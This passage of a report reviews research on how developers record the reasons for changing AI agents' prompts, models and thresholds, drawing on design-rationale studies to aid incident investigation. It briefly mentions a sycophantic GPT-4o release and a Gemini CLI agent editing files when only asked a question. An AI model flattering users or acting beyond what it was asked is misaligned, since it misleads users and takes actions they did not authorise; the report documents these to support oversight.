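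The final sample had 496 units, each either a pull request or a commit made outside one. In 236 units (48%), the developers gave a reason for changing the instructions. In 208 (42%), they explained only the accompanying code change, such as a new feature. In the other 52 (10%), they gave no reason at all.

The 42% could make an incident harder to investigate. For example, a pull request might add a tool for deleting files and also rewrite the rule on when the agent must ask for permission. A good explanation of why users need the tool would not explain why the rule was reworded, and an investigator may need to know that after a bad deletion.

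Developers explained their edits best when they were trying to change how the model behaved. In 146 of the 150 units that cited the model's behaviour, they gave a direct reason for the new instructions. One pull request for Gemini CLI was titled "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question". An investigator could learn from even this short title what had gone wrong and what to test.

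Only 13 units cited safety or security as a reason. Paixão and colleagues also looked at units that modified text about permissions and operations that are hard to reverse. Of the 24 that gave a reason, two cited safety. The developers may still have had safety in mind in the others, because 13 of the 24 cited the model's behaviour, and stopping an agent from editing files without permission could come under either heading. But someone who searched the history for the word "safety" would miss most of the relevant changes.

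The rise from 6.7% to 48% isn't evidence of progress, because Paixão and colleagues searched many more places for reasons and studied four prominent products instead of 243 assorted projects. Where they looked probably made a large difference, since developers gave no reason in 38% of the commits made outside a pull request, compared with 7% of the pull requests. Pull requests have more room for an explanation, and a reviewer may ask for one. But there were only 56 commits outside pull requests, and they may have been less important changes.

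The reason for a change can also be spread over several documents. Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, describe an example from the public repository for .NET, a programming platform. An agent's attempt to change a cryptography test was rejected. A second agent, which reviewed such outcomes, proposed a rule to send similar cases to the responsible experts. Its automatic submission failed, so the proposal remained as an issue until a reviewed pull request put the rule into effect. An investigator could reconstruct all of this from public records, but could not learn about the rejected attempt from the new rule alone.

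Commit messages look more informative in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), by Wu, Gong and colleagues, which examined how developers adapted published skills for their own use. A skill is a package of instructions and supporting files that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The researchers read 277 sets of commit messages, and only 9% gave no reason for the changes.

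That figure overstates how often individual messages give a reason, because a set could contain several messages and counted if only one of them gave a reason. The most common kind of reason, found in 76.2% of the sets, was an objective such as adding a feature or supporting another platform. Wu and colleagues point out that such an objective describes what the developer did but not why anyone needed it. Fewer than half of the sets (45.1%) described a problem with the skill.

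The messages were also an unreliable guide to the changes. About 60% of the kinds of change the researchers inferred from the messages had no match in the edited files. Some of the mismatch may be because short messages are hard to classify, but an investigator would be unwise to rely on the messages without reading the edits.

Sometimes the change history doesn't seem to show the reason at all. In *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the standing rules that developers write for AI coding tools. They analysed 1,540 rule changes in public projects and concluded that the main drivers were expanding the context given to the AI (29.17%) and adding detail to it (26.59%). But 77.78% of the 99 developers they surveyed said they changed rules to correct the AI's errors.

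Both results could be right. The survey respondents had not necessarily worked on the projects in the sample, so their habits may differ. It's also possible that a developer who catches the AI using an outdated library adds a rule naming the new one, and the history then shows a helpful addition but not the error that prompted it. That omission matters if somebody later deletes the rule because it looks unnecessary. Anthropic's engineers made a similar mistake with their sampling workaround, although they knew why they had added it.

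Missing reasons also make it hard to tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. Many projects keep separate instruction files for different coding agents. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) compared 386 pairs of matching sections from such files and found that the guidance diverged in 16.1% of them. In Dawarich, an open-source location history app, one file tells agents to check JavaScript formatting with a program called Prettier, while the other requires a different program, Biome. Shanto and colleagues accept that such differences may be intentional, but a newcomer can't tell unless someone wrote down the reason or is still around to ask.

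All these projects are public, and no known study measures how often companies record reasons in their private repositories and ticket systems. Paixão and colleagues come closest because they studied coding agents that OpenAI, Google and Alibaba develop in the open, but staff at those companies may have discussed changes privately. The researchers had to leave Claude Code out of this part of the study because Anthropic keeps its code history private.

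### Model versions and thresholds

Research on prompts covers only part of an agent's configuration. Khelifi and colleagues studied files that define recurring jobs for agents on GitHub. Each file has settings, such as the model, permissions and schedule, followed by written instructions. Of 8,575 changes to these files, 44.8% affected only the settings, 37.8% affected only the instructions, and nearly all the rest affected both. The researchers did not examine the reasons for the changes or report how many replaced the model.

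No known study measures how often teams record a reason for changing a threshold, and there is no good figure for model swaps either. Tafreshipour and colleagues found three specific messages about adapting a prompt to new technology. One of them, "adjust prompt for gpt-4-turbo", explains why the prompt was edited but not why the model was chosen. Paixão and colleagues deliberately excluded the model's name from the material they compared.

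This gap is unfortunate, because a changed number is harder to interpret than a changed sentence. A new line telling an agent not to edit files when a user has only asked a question suggests what problem it was meant to fix. But if a refund threshold goes from 0.90 to 0.80, an investigator can't tell from the numbers alone whether the team wanted to save reviewers' time or had switched to a model that gives lower confidence scores for equally good decisions.

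### Making the reason a required field

Recording habits may be fairly easy to change. *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (Ma and Lopes, 2023) describes an experiment in autumn 2022 in a course at the University of California, Irvine, where groups of students were building a search engine. The researchers modified GitHub Desktop, an app for making commits, which normally asks for a summary and an optional description. They labelled these boxes "what" and "why" and required students to fill in both.

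Ma and Lopes asked half of the student groups to use the modified app and the rest to use the official one. They did not tell the students how the versions differed or teach them to write commit messages. They then sorted 801 messages by the standards of Tian and colleagues.

| Tool | Messages | Gave both what and why | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified app | 125 | 76.0% | 16 words |
| Official app | 571 | 17.2% | 4 words |
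| Command line | 105 | 27.6% | 5 words |

The difference is large, but the experiment was loosely controlled. Students could ignore the request and use another tool, so the groups that followed instructions may have been the more conscientious ones. Only 125 messages came from the modified app, and Ma and Lopes excluded commits when they could not determine which tool the student had used. They also changed the labels and made the second box compulsory at the same time, so we can't tell which change had more effect.

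Even though the box was compulsory, 23.2% of the messages from the modified app lacked a meaningful reason. Software can check that a box contains text more easily than it can check that the text is worth reading. One message that Ma and Lopes classed as explaining neither what changed nor why read "added STUFF (justification: xx)". The experiment did not test whether professional teams would take the box more seriously because they have to maintain their software for years, or resent it as paperwork.

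## What does it cost to capture reasons, and who bears the cost?

Students recorded more reasons when a "why" box was compulsory, but filling in such a box means stopping work, thinking of a reason and typing it in. That time and disruption is the capture cost. Researchers in design rationale, the study of how to record and reuse the reasons behind design decisions, have struggled with it for decades. Nearly all their evidence comes from planning, building design and ordinary software, so it applies to AI agents only by analogy.

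### How the research began

The field grew out of the work of Horst Rittel, a design theorist. By 1967, Rittel had come to see design problems as "wicked", or fundamentally unlike the well-defined problems of science (Dutoit, McCall et al., *Rationale Management in Software Engineering*, 2006). A wicked problem has no definitive formulation or measure of success, and people who explain it differently will look for different solutions (Horner and Atwood, *Effective Design Rationale*, 2006).

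Rittel therefore wanted people to argue about such problems openly. His Issue-Based Information System (IBIS) was a method for laying out an argument, not software. In the 1970s and 1980s he used it on large planning and policy projects for the United Nations, the European Commission and the West German government. A project typically covered 30 to 50 issues, because Rittel left out any question that nobody disputed. A later variant included undisputed questions and typically covered 200 to 400 issues, which made the record more complete but gave people far more to write.

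In the mid-1980s Jeff Conklin, a software researcher, read Rittel's writings and built gIBIS, a program that displayed issues and arguments as a linked diagram. Other researchers built similar tools. They hoped designers would record their reasoning during meetings so that people maintaining the system years later could find the reasons for a decision. In 1991 MacLean and colleagues published a rival method called Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC).

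### One decision in three forms

Suppose a company's refund agent runs on model A, which the provider will retire in June. Model B is cheaper, but in a test on 200 past refund requests, it approved four that staff had refused. Raising the agent's approval threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would have sent three of those four to a human. The team decides to switch to model B and raise the threshold.

In IBIS, a question is an issue, each proposed answer is a position, and people attach arguments to positions or to other arguments. The final choice is the resolution.

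- Issue: How should the refund agent run after model A's retirement?
  - Position: Use model B and keep the threshold at 0.90.
    - For: Model B is cheaper.
    - Against: It approved four refunds that staff had refused.
      - Against this argument: Staff were wrong to refuse one of them.
  - Position: Use model B and raise the threshold to 0.95.
    - For: A human would have seen three of the four refunds.
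    - Against: Reviewers will have more cases to check.
  - Position: Stay on model A until June.
    - For: The team has already adapted the prompt to it.
    - Against: The team will face the same choice in June.
- Resolution: Use model B and raise the threshold to 0.95.

QOC requires the team to state its criteria and assess each option against them. The question here would be "Which model and threshold should the refund agent use?"

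| Criterion | Model A, 0.90 | Model B, 0.90 | Model B, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost per request | − | + | + |
| Few wrong refunds | + | − | + |
| Little work for reviewers | + | + | − |
| Available after June | − | + | + |

The team can attach arguments to any of these assessments, and it records its decision as model B at 0.95. The table makes omissions easy to spot. In the IBIS version, nobody compared the cost of all three positions.

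But QOC deals only with questions about features of the thing being designed. A team using IBIS could add the issue "Why does model B approve refunds that staff refuse?", which doesn't fit naturally into QOC because the answer isn't a feature of the agent. An incident investigator might well find the discussion of that issue more useful than the table.

The third form is much newer. Michael Nygard described the architecture decision record in *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), a post for the software company Cognitect. It is a short text file, one or two pages long, that a team stores with its code. Here is a brief one for the same decision:

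> **ADR 12: Model B for refund decisions**
>
> **Status:** Accepted
>
> **Context:** The provider will retire model A in June. Model B is cheaper. In a test on 200 past refund requests, it approved four that staff had refused. A threshold of 0.95 would have sent three of the four to a reviewer.
>
> **Decision:** We will run the refund agent on model B and raise the approval threshold from 0.90 to 0.95.
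>
> **Consequences:** Each request will cost less. Reviewers will have more cases to check. Some wrong refunds will still go through.

Nygard wanted teams to list a decision's bad consequences as well as its good ones. A team that later reverses the decision keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

The record is the easiest of the three to read, but it leaves out the option of staying on model A. Nygard's format has no heading for rejected alternatives, so they appear only if the writer thinks to mention them. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that all three formats also lack a place for the authority or rule that settled the matter. A reviewer asking why people let a change through would want to know that.

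### What happened when teams tried it

The best-known early trial of IBIS was a development project at NCR, a computer manufacturer, described in *Report on a Development Project Use of an Issue-Based Information System* (Yakemovic and Conklin, 1990). The trial used both gIBIS and a plain-text version called itIBIS. Recording the reasoning was useful during both requirements work and design, and it helped the team communicate.

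Conklin created gIBIS, so he was not a neutral judge of it. Dutoit and colleagues also cite this work when they warn that successes often depended on a champion, someone who promotes the method within the team. They don't expect most projects to have one.

Encouraged by the NCR trial, Conklin and others turned the idea into a commercial product, QuestMap. In *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) say that it saw long-term industrial use in a few isolated cases, one lasting about a decade. QuestMap did not survive commercially, but its successor, Compendium, had been used on more than 100 projects over ten years, though many had nothing to do with software.

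In a more recent account, Keeling and Runde describe a team of nine IBM developers who used architecture decision records while building part of the Watson Discovery Service, and wrote more than 80 of them in about two years. Keeling, the technical lead, estimated that a record took "maybe 10 minutes" to write once the team had made the decision. At that rate, 80 records would take a little over 13 hours, which is very little for nine people over two years.

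But the estimate leaves out a lot of work. Colleagues reviewed each record as they would review code, and many of the early ones went back and forth repeatedly. Some combined several decisions or listed only one consequence, while others were general guidelines that did not belong in a decision record. Keeling and another experienced developer, Eric Kaun, spent a lot of time coaching people and commenting on drafts. Nearly everyone could write a good record after a few months of practice, but after two years only about half the team did so regularly. Many of the team's services had no records, or only one or two from the beginning.

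The team also noticed that its most troublesome service had only two records, while services of the same age with far fewer problems had nearly a dozen. This may be weak evidence that writing records helps. Keeling's explanation is that nobody had thought the troublesome service's design through, so the team had little to record.

This experience report is unusual in giving any figure for the time spent. In 1994 Buckingham Shum and Hammond surveyed research on argument-based methods such as IBIS and QOC, under the subtitle "what use at what cost?" They found surprisingly weak evidence that the methods were usable or useful, given the effort that had gone into building tools for them. Burge's *Design rationale* (2008) similarly found that many of the research projects, perhaps most, had done little or no empirical evaluation, and that few studies had asked what working developers needed. Burge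 wrote that after more than 30 years it was still uncertain whether the value of a rationale would justify the cost of collecting it.

### Why designers resisted

The costs were poorly measured, but researchers broadly agreed that capturing reasons had not worked in practice. Dutoit and colleagues write that designers resisted it whatever format researchers gave them. Better formats alone were therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

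One difficulty is that people have to classify their thoughts while they are still deciding. Buckingham Shum studied videos of software designers learning to use QOC on paper and found that they also had to separate ideas that a speaker had run together, decide whether each was a question, an option or a criterion, give it a short and meaningful name, and link it to the rest. An engineer might say, "B's cheaper, but we'd have to raise the threshold or it'll pay people it shouldn't." That remark contains two options and two criteria, and someone has to separate them before the conversation moves on.

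Recording reasons may also interrupt the thinking being recorded. Fischer and colleagues made this argument in *Making Argumentation Serve Design* (1991), drawing on Donald Schön's theory of how professionals work. Schön distinguished skilled, intuitive action from deliberate reflection and held that people can't do both at once. Designers switch to reflection when something unexpected happens and intuition no longer helps. A tool that makes them explain themselves while they are working intuitively could make the design worse.

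Horner and Atwood argue that designers who run into trouble are concentrating on the problem and have little energy left for writing down their reasons. During routine work, the same designers may see no need to record anything. Recording reasons afterwards avoids the interruption, but by then people may have forgotten what they considered or left the project.

Designers also know things they can't easily put into words. An engineer who has read thousands of an agent's replies may sense that a new model is overconfident and raise the threshold without being able to say exactly why. Horner and Atwood note that discussion with colleagues can draw out some of this tacit knowledge. But discussion takes the designers' time and tends to bring out what matters for the current problem, which may not be what a later reader needs.

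Jonathan Grudin, who studied why software for groups fails, argued that such systems tend to fail when the people who do the work are not the people who benefit. Recording reasons fits this pattern closely, because the writer does the work immediately and the benefit goes later to someone unknown, if to anyone. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale*, a page from a research group that worked on the problem, adds that designers find documentation duller than designing.

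Grudin thought the case for recording reasons was weakest for off-the-shelf software. Most such products fail commercially, and Grudin put the share of projects that are never completed at up to 90%. Recorded reasons are of no use once a project fails, and the time spent recording them could even contribute to the failure. Grudin saw stronger incentives to record reasons for software that organisations build for their own use or under competitive contracts.

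By this reasoning, a team running an agent may be better placed than many of the projects Grudin considered. The agent is already in use, so a failure may appear within weeks, when the engineer who made the change is probably still there and may have to help investigate. The incentive to record reasons is weaker if one team changes the agent and another handles its incidents.

Writing down a reason can also expose the writer to blame. Dutoit and colleagues suggest that designers may want to hide their real reasons from managers or the public, or to protect themselves from lawsuits. This matters especially for incident reviews. A reviewer would like to find a sentence such as "We accept that some wrong refunds will go through", but an engineer who expects a hostile review has good reason to leave it out.

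Reducing the work of writing records can leave more work for readers. Horner and Atwood warn that readers may be unable to use a quick, incomplete record or may draw the wrong conclusion from it. For example, a team could record every meeting on video with almost no effort, but an investigator would then have to watch hours of footage to find the two minutes about a threshold. Horner and Atwood consider the failure to reduce the burden on readers a major shortcoming of the field.

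### Lighter formats

Shipman and Marshall concluded that the structure itself was the obstacle and argued for letting designers write informally. MacLean and colleagues defended structure, and Buckingham Shum and colleagues explained that the effort of sorting ideas into questions, options and criteria makes people notice distinctions and gaps. Someone who skips the sorting saves time but may understand the decision less well.

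Architecture decision records are a compromise, with a few headings and free text under each. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) says they are popular with agile teams, which work in short cycles, because they are easy to adopt. The paper adds that they are less expressive for fairly complex decisions.

*One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) tested whether the shortest format is also the best. Two of the researchers first compared five templates and rated Nygard's and MADR highest. The researchers then tested those two with 33 undergraduates. Nygard's template had the better overall score, which combined how easily students identified the main parts of a record, how long they took to write one, how often they looked for help, how objective they found the template and whether they would recommend it.

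This supports the claim that a short template is easier for beginners. But a shorter template is usually quicker to fill in, and none of these measures shows whether another person could later understand the decision from the record. The score therefore reflects the writer's effort much better than the reader's.

Not every team keeps recording its decisions, even when doing so takes little effort. Buchgeher and colleagues found 921 public GitHub repositories with at least one architecture decision record. According to *Context Matters* (2026), about half had fewer than five, which suggests that many teams tried the practice and gave it up. Some of those projects may have had few big decisions to record, or may have moved their records elsewhere. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) explains that the search covered only Markdown text files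 with certain words in their names and locations, so it would have missed records in a company wiki.

Projects that have a proper system for their records look more committed. *Premise Recovery in Software Design* (2026) examined repositories from the same list that keep numbered records in a dedicated folder, and found 1,060 records in 36 of them, an average of about 29 each. In 29 of the 36, developers had marked at least one record as superseded, so somebody had returned to it after the original decision. However, the study's software could not read a status in 283 records (27%), because the formatting was unusual or information was missing.

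Another problem with using architecture decision records for agents is that teams generally reserve them for big choices, such as which database to use. *Lore* (2026) points out that smaller decisions are far more numerous and that their reasons are the ones most often lost. At IBM, Runde's favourite example of a bad record said only that a certain number was configurable. It made sense to leave that out of a record of the system's architecture, but an agent's behaviour can depend heavily on one number. A team that copied IBM's rule might record why it chose a model but not why it changed a threshold.

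### Recording reasons during review

Another way to reduce the work of recording reasons is to save the explanations people already give. Designers have to explain their ideas to coworkers anyway, and Dutoit and colleagues note that capturing this communication need not be a separate task. Code review is a convenient place to capture it, because the person proposing a change has to persuade a reviewer and the discussion stays attached to the change.

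Paixão and colleagues found that developers explain pull requests more often than other commits, which fits this idea but doesn't show that review made the difference. The IBM team chose to put its decision records through pull requests, and Runde says the comments taught him to think beyond the obvious consequences of a decision. Reviewers do part of the work in this arrangement, as the long exchanges over early drafts showed.

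*Lore* proposes putting the reasons in the commit message, where they stay attached to the change and nobody has to maintain a separate file. This would suit an agent whose prompts and thresholds are stored with its code, but it would not help when someone changes a setting in a control panel that has no commits or reviews.

### Helping the people who decide

The most direct answer to Grudin is to make the record useful to the people writing it. Buckingham Shum and colleagues did this by having a trained person draw an IBIS map on a shared screen during meetings, so everyone could see which arguments had been made. They report that people argue less personally when they are discussing a diagram, and become unhappy if their contributions don't appear on it. In one project, a team assessing a company's risks from the year 2000 computer problem also converted its map into documents it had to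 produce anyway.

Buckingham Shum and colleagues acknowledge that mapping slows a meeting down, but they think this can be helpful. Despite the apparent conflict, their view is compatible with Fischer's argument about interruption if the timing is right. A group that can't agree on a new model has already stopped working intuitively and may benefit from seeing its arguments laid out. An engineer quickly adjusting a threshold is more likely to find a map a nuisance.

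The evidence for these benefits comes from people who developed and promoted the method, and they say much of it is anecdotal. The method also needs a skilled mapper. Training takes two days, but learning to use the method confidently in meetings takes longer, and some people who attend the course never use it at work.

Decision records seem to help their writers in a similar way. When Runde reminded colleagues at IBM to write one, they sometimes found that they couldn't explain the consequences of a decision, which usually exposed a gap in the design. Nygard reported that six to ten developers who had joined projects with decision records all appreciated the context, but they were describing what they gained as readers, and the practice was only about three months old. Ahmeti and colleagues, whose study Nogueira and colleagues summarise, surveyed developers at a company before and after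 it introduced decision records. Satisfaction rose and the team relied less on individual memory. But the researchers helped introduce the records, so the developers may have been responding partly to the attention.

Even people who benefit from writing records may need reminding. Keeling says that only a few members of the IBM team thought to write records unprompted, and that he sometimes had to assign the job to someone who had been in the discussion. Runde, who was sceptical at first but came to value the records, wondered whether the team would still have been using them without Keeling and Kaun.

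## Are recorded reasons used later, and do they stay accurate?

The IBM team found that writing down a decision can help the people making it, but an incident investigator has to find the record later and make sense of it. Researchers have mostly tested this later use with people who maintain or redesign existing systems. None of the studies below involved AI agents or incident reviews.

The word "useful" causes some confusion in this research because it can mean that readers say they value recorded reasons, that they consult them, or that they do better work with them. An engineer can praise decision records in a survey without having opened one for a year, and another can read a record carefully and still make the wrong change.

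### Do people value recorded reasons?

Burge's doctoral thesis, *Software Engineering Using design RATionale* (2005), starts from the complaint that people don't use recorded reasons enough, even though everyone agrees they are useful. One explanation it offers is that the uses researchers have proposed are not compelling enough to justify the effort of recording.

*Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation* (Falessi, Cantone and Kruchten, 2008) describes a survey in which Tang and colleagues asked architects in industry how important they considered records of design rationale and which kinds of information they used most. The survey measured opinions and reported use, so it can't show how often the architects opened a record when they had a problem to solve, or whether the record helped.

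Designers who try a method for recording their reasons can also have a poor opinion of it. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of Design Rationale* (Sutcliffe and Ryan, 1997) describes a study in which about twelve software designers at one company were taught the QOC method and then used it to plan a safety device for a gas jet. The six who gave feedback rated its usefulness for their own field at 3 out of 7 on average. Eight months later, none of the designers had used it again, and none expected to.

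The designers had about twenty minutes of teaching, fifteen minutes of practice and no encouragement from management afterwards, so this was hardly a fair trial. One explanation they gave was that they mostly modified existing software and so saw few occasions to record new design reasoning. But people who modify existing software are also the most likely to want the reasons behind earlier decisions, and these designers had no collection of them to read. Sutcliffe and Ryan suggest that a company might need to start with a library of useful records before its staff see the point of adding more.

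### Do people consult them?

Studies of designers at work have found that they want to know the reasons for design decisions. Stefik and other researchers interviewed designers of heating, ventilation and air-conditioning systems and observed them writing and using documents on realistic projects. The designers often opened a document to find out why someone had made a decision, but the reason often wasn't there. Kuffner and Ullman (1990) studied mechanical engineers modifying existing designs and also found that the documentation typically lacked some of the information the engineers wanted.

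In *An Empirical Evaluation of Design Rationale Documents*, Karsenty (1996) studied designers who had to reuse an earlier design. The designers received documents explaining the decisions behind it, and Karsenty examined which of their questions the documents answered.

Later accounts of the result disagree. According to Burge and Brown (2006), in *Rationale-Based Support for Software Maintenance*, half of the designers' questions were about the reasons for the design, and the documents answered 41% of those. Sutcliffe and Ryan report that the documents answered 41% of all the questions. (The accounts even differ on what the designers were working on. Sutcliffe and Ryan describe a problem in mechanical engineering, while Falessi and colleagues call it a software project.)

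If Burge and Brown are right, the documents answered only about a fifth of the designers' questions and failed to answer most of those about reasons. If Sutcliffe and Ryan are right, and half the questions were about reasons, the documents may have answered as many as four in five of those. Sutcliffe and Ryan's examples of unanswered questions are weak evidence for their version, because they concern interfaces and how the device worked, which a record of reasons wouldn't normally cover.

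In Karsenty's study, designers looked for reasons and sometimes found them, but the study doesn't show that they reused the design more successfully. The designers also had the documents to hand, so they were more likely to consult them than they would be in ordinary work.

Some records go unread. *Reusing design information*, an investigation of service design projects, describes designers who used templates to set out their reasons but did not reuse the content in other projects. Its author suspects that social factors affected reuse, since people valued some documents more for representing a consensus, or for who had produced them, than for their contents. These designers were not investigating failures, which may give people a stronger motive to read old records than a new project does.

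### Do people do better work with them?

Three experiments compared people's performance with and without recorded reasons. Bratthall and colleagues ran the earliest, which Burge and Brown summarise. Falessi, Cantone and Becker ran the largest, reported in *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (2006). In the other, Burge and Brown tested SEURAT, a maintenance tool they had built.

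| Experiment | Participants | Task | Correctness with reasons | Speed with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bratthall and colleagues (2000) | 17 people from industry and universities | Predict the effects of changes to two complex systems | Better on one system, inconclusive on the other | Faster on one system, inconclusive on the other |
| Falessi and colleagues (2006) | 50 master's students | Make design decisions after the requirements changed | Better | No difference |
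| Burge and Brown (2006) | 20 graduate students and professionals | Make three kinds of change to a room-booking program | Not the main measure | Faster on average, but not statistically significant |

In an experiment by Bratthall and colleagues, 17 participants had to work out what a requested change would affect, as engineers do before altering a large system to avoid breaking parts of it. A document explaining the design was clearly helpful for one of the two systems, and participants also considered it helpful. The result for the other system was inconclusive, and with so few participants it is hard to tell why. In their 2008 paper, Falessi and colleagues cite the experiment as showing a clear improvement and omit the inconclusive result.

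In a 2006 experiment by Falessi and colleagues, students took over the design of a fictional hospital management system whose requirements had changed and whose original designers had left. Teams running AI agents will recognise this situation. Each student dealt with two earlier decisions and could see what had been decided in both cases, but the designers' reasons in only one.

Students working alone and in teams of five made significantly better decisions when they had the recorded reasons. They took about as long either way, perhaps because reading the record took up any time it saved.

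The format of the record may explain part of this benefit. It scored each goal for importance and each option for how well it met that goal. When a requirement changed, a student could adjust one score and see whether another option now came out ahead. A note such as "we chose model B because it was cheaper" doesn't let a reader do that, so the result may not carry over to the short notes most teams write. The participants were also students working on an invented project. *A Toolbox for Software Architecture Design*, Falessi's doctoral thesis, includes the experiment and treats it as certain that recording reasons helps, which is more than one such experiment can support.

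SEURAT works inside Eclipse, a program for writing code. Developers record each decision with its alternatives, arguments and assumptions, and link the chosen alternative to the code that implements it. A small mark on the file's icon then shows later developers that reasons are available.

SEURAT can also re-evaluate a decision when an assumption behind it changes. In the room-booking program, the developers had stored a room's name and its building as one piece of text, partly because they assumed customers normally combined the two. If a maintainer marks that assumption as no longer true, the tool compares the alternatives again and warns that storing the names separately now has more support. If the maintainer switches to that alternative, the tool reports a conflict with another decision about how to represent a room.

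Burge and Brown split participants into two groups with similar experience. One group used Eclipse alone, while the other also had SEURAT and the recorded reasons. The researchers timed how long participants took to find the code they needed to change and to finish the task. The SEURAT group was faster on average, and less expert participants gained more than experts, but with so few participants the difference in speed could easily have been due to chance. Most people who used SEURAT said it was useful.

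Even a statistically significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the SEURAT group had both the recorded reasons and a tool that linked them to the right files. Any time saved might have come from the links alone. Most users approved of the tool, although the experiment had not shown that it made them faster.

### Which parts of a record do readers need?

A full rationale takes a long time to write, so it would help to know which parts people will need. In the 2008 experiment, which Falessi also describes, fifty people used the records of 25 decisions for five purposes and rated how useful each kind of information was for each purpose. Ratings for the same kind of information varied significantly with the purpose.

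In *The value of design rationale information*, Falessi, Briand and colleagues (2013) report two experiments with a total of 75 master's students. They again found that the value of an item, such as an assumption or a related requirement, depended on the reader's task. They calculated that the records would be about half as long if designers recorded only the items that readers had needed at least half of the time.

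This helps a team that knows what its readers will be doing. A team recording a change to an agent usually doesn't know that, because it can't predict the next failure. Falessi and colleagues list this unpredictability as one reason people document everything or nothing.

The five purposes in the 2008 experiment also did not include incident investigation. They were detecting mistaken beliefs about possible solutions, detecting misunderstood requirements, checking a design, finding conflicts between new requirements and old decisions, and judging the impact of a change. Information that seldom matters for these purposes could matter a lot after a failure. For example, if a team overruled a tester's doubt about an agent, someone planning the next change might have little use for a record of that doubt, but an incident reviewer might want to see it first.

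### How a record decays

A recorded reason can be accurate when it is written and become misleading later. For example, the refund agent's decision record explains why the team chose model B and a threshold of 0.95. If the team later moves to model C and lowers the threshold to 0.90, but nobody marks the old record as superseded, a newcomer may think 0.95 is the current setting, or raise the threshold again to solve a problem that only model B had.

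*Premise Recovery in Software Design* found that teams sometimes mark old records as superseded, but the study doesn't show how many other records should have been marked. The scoring format that Falessi and colleagues tested in 2006 makes updating easier because it separates the importance of a goal from how well each option meets it. A new model would change only the scores for the options. SEURAT also saves people from tracing the effects of a false assumption by hand. In both cases, someone must first notice that something has changed and enter the change in the software.

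Developers often explain a change on another page and link to it in the commit message, but these links can break too. In *18 Million Links in Commit Messages*, Xiao, Baltes and colleagues (2023) collected about 18.2 million links from 23,110 GitHub repositories. The links led to about 6.7 million different addresses, 70% of which no longer worked.

That number overstates how much useful information was lost. Most of the sites with many dead links hosted repositories for Subversion, an older version control program. When a project moves from Subversion to Git, the old address often ends up in the commit message, and readers usually lose nothing important when it stops working. Only 8% of the GitHub addresses were dead. The researchers also counted redirected addresses as inaccessible, along with pages behind a login that a company's own investigator might be able to open.

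Xiao and colleagues examined 1,145 links more closely and found that 14% had become unavailable. The sample deliberately included many links to rarely cited sites, so 14% is not an estimate for commit messages in general. They also checked whether the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had a copy of each page on three dates a year apart. It had copies on all three dates for 85% of the tutorials and articles, but for only 41% of the bug reports. A bug report is more likely than a tutorial to explain why a project made a particular change, so the pages investigators most want may be the hardest to recover.

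A link can still work even though the page has changed since the developer read it. Of 361 discussions on the programming site Stack Overflow that developers had cited in commit messages, 61% had later changed through edits, new comments or new answers. An AI team that links a prompt change to a live page of test results could have the same problem.

In one of the researchers' examples, a link failed within six days. In September 2016 a developer changed a test setting to ignore a fault in an outside module, and in the commit message linked to a report of the fault. Three days later a reviewer asked what the setting did. By the time a colleague replied, three days after that, the module had disappeared from GitHub and the link was dead. The reviewer still got an answer, because the message also named the fault in a few words and the colleague knew about it.

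A record can decay even if every word and link is intact. According to the refund record, model B approved four refunds that staff had refused. A year later, the refund policy may have changed and the staff may have left, so a reader can't tell whether those were four serious mistakes or four borderline cases. The team noted in discussion that staff had been wrong to refuse one of them, but left this out of the decision record because everyone on the team knew it at the time. There are no good figures for this kind of loss, because dead links are far easier to count than forgotten context.

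Finally, people may not find the record. It might be in an old ticket system, or describe the change in words nobody would think to search for. SEURAT's marks on files are one remedy, since a developer sees them without searching. For a threshold in a control panel, someone would have to build a similar link there.

### When people tidy the record

Some records are inaccurate from the start because people seldom reach decisions in the orderly way a written rationale suggests. In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), David Parnas and Paul Clements argued that no real software project derives its design step by step from its requirements. Customers don't know exactly what they want, some facts emerge only during construction, and designers may start with an idea they already wanted to try.

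Parnas and Clements recommended that designers fake an orderly process by writing the documents it would have produced and correcting them as they learn more. Mathematicians do something similar when they publish a polished proof instead of the clumsy one they found first, because their readers care much more about whether the theorem is true than about how the proof was discovered. Similarly, a programmer who has to change a system needs a clear explanation of its design and can do without the history of every wrong turn.

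Parnas and Clements wanted the tidied record to include the options designers had considered and rejected, with the reasons, so that maintainers would not have to work them out again. The experiment by Bratthall and colleagues gives their argument some support, because a rationale written after the design existed still helped participants with one of the systems.

The argument is weaker for incident reviews, because an investigator wants to know how people reached a decision. Suppose an engineer raised the refund threshold to 0.95 because it felt safer, and only then ran the test on 200 past requests. A tidied record would give the test as the reason. This would do a maintainer little harm, since the test does support the threshold. But it could mislead a reviewer trying to find out why the team tested so few requests, because the real reason may be that the engineer had already decided.

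OpenAI's decision to launch the sycophantic version of GPT-4o is a similar case. A tidy account of the reasons could have listed the good evaluation results and left out the testers' feeling that something was slightly off, since OpenAI launched the model anyway. It would have correctly explained the launch but omitted the detail that later led OpenAI to change its launch process.

The timing of the tidying also matters. If an engineer cleans up a note the day after a decision, the result is probably close to what the team believed. Tidying after a failure is more worrying, because knowing the outcome can distort people's memory. A team that keeps its records in Git can at least check when someone edited them.

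### How maintenance differs from investigating an incident

Incident investigators, like maintainers, have to understand a system that other people have changed. Their work is most similar when the maintainer is repairing a fault. Burge and Brown argue that if a failure occurs because an assumption no longer holds, the recorded reasons can sometimes show which parts of the code depend on that assumption. This should also work for an agent. If a new model's confidence scores use a different scale, a team could search its records for every threshold that relied on the old scale.

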